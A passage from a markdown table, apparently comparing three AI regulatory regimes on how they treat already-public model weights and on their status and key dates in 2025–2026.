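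| **Weights that are already public** | Not affected | Exempt | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| **Status** | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Proposed on 16 October 2026, with comments due by 15 November; exporters must register certain transfers in the meantime | Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of fines |
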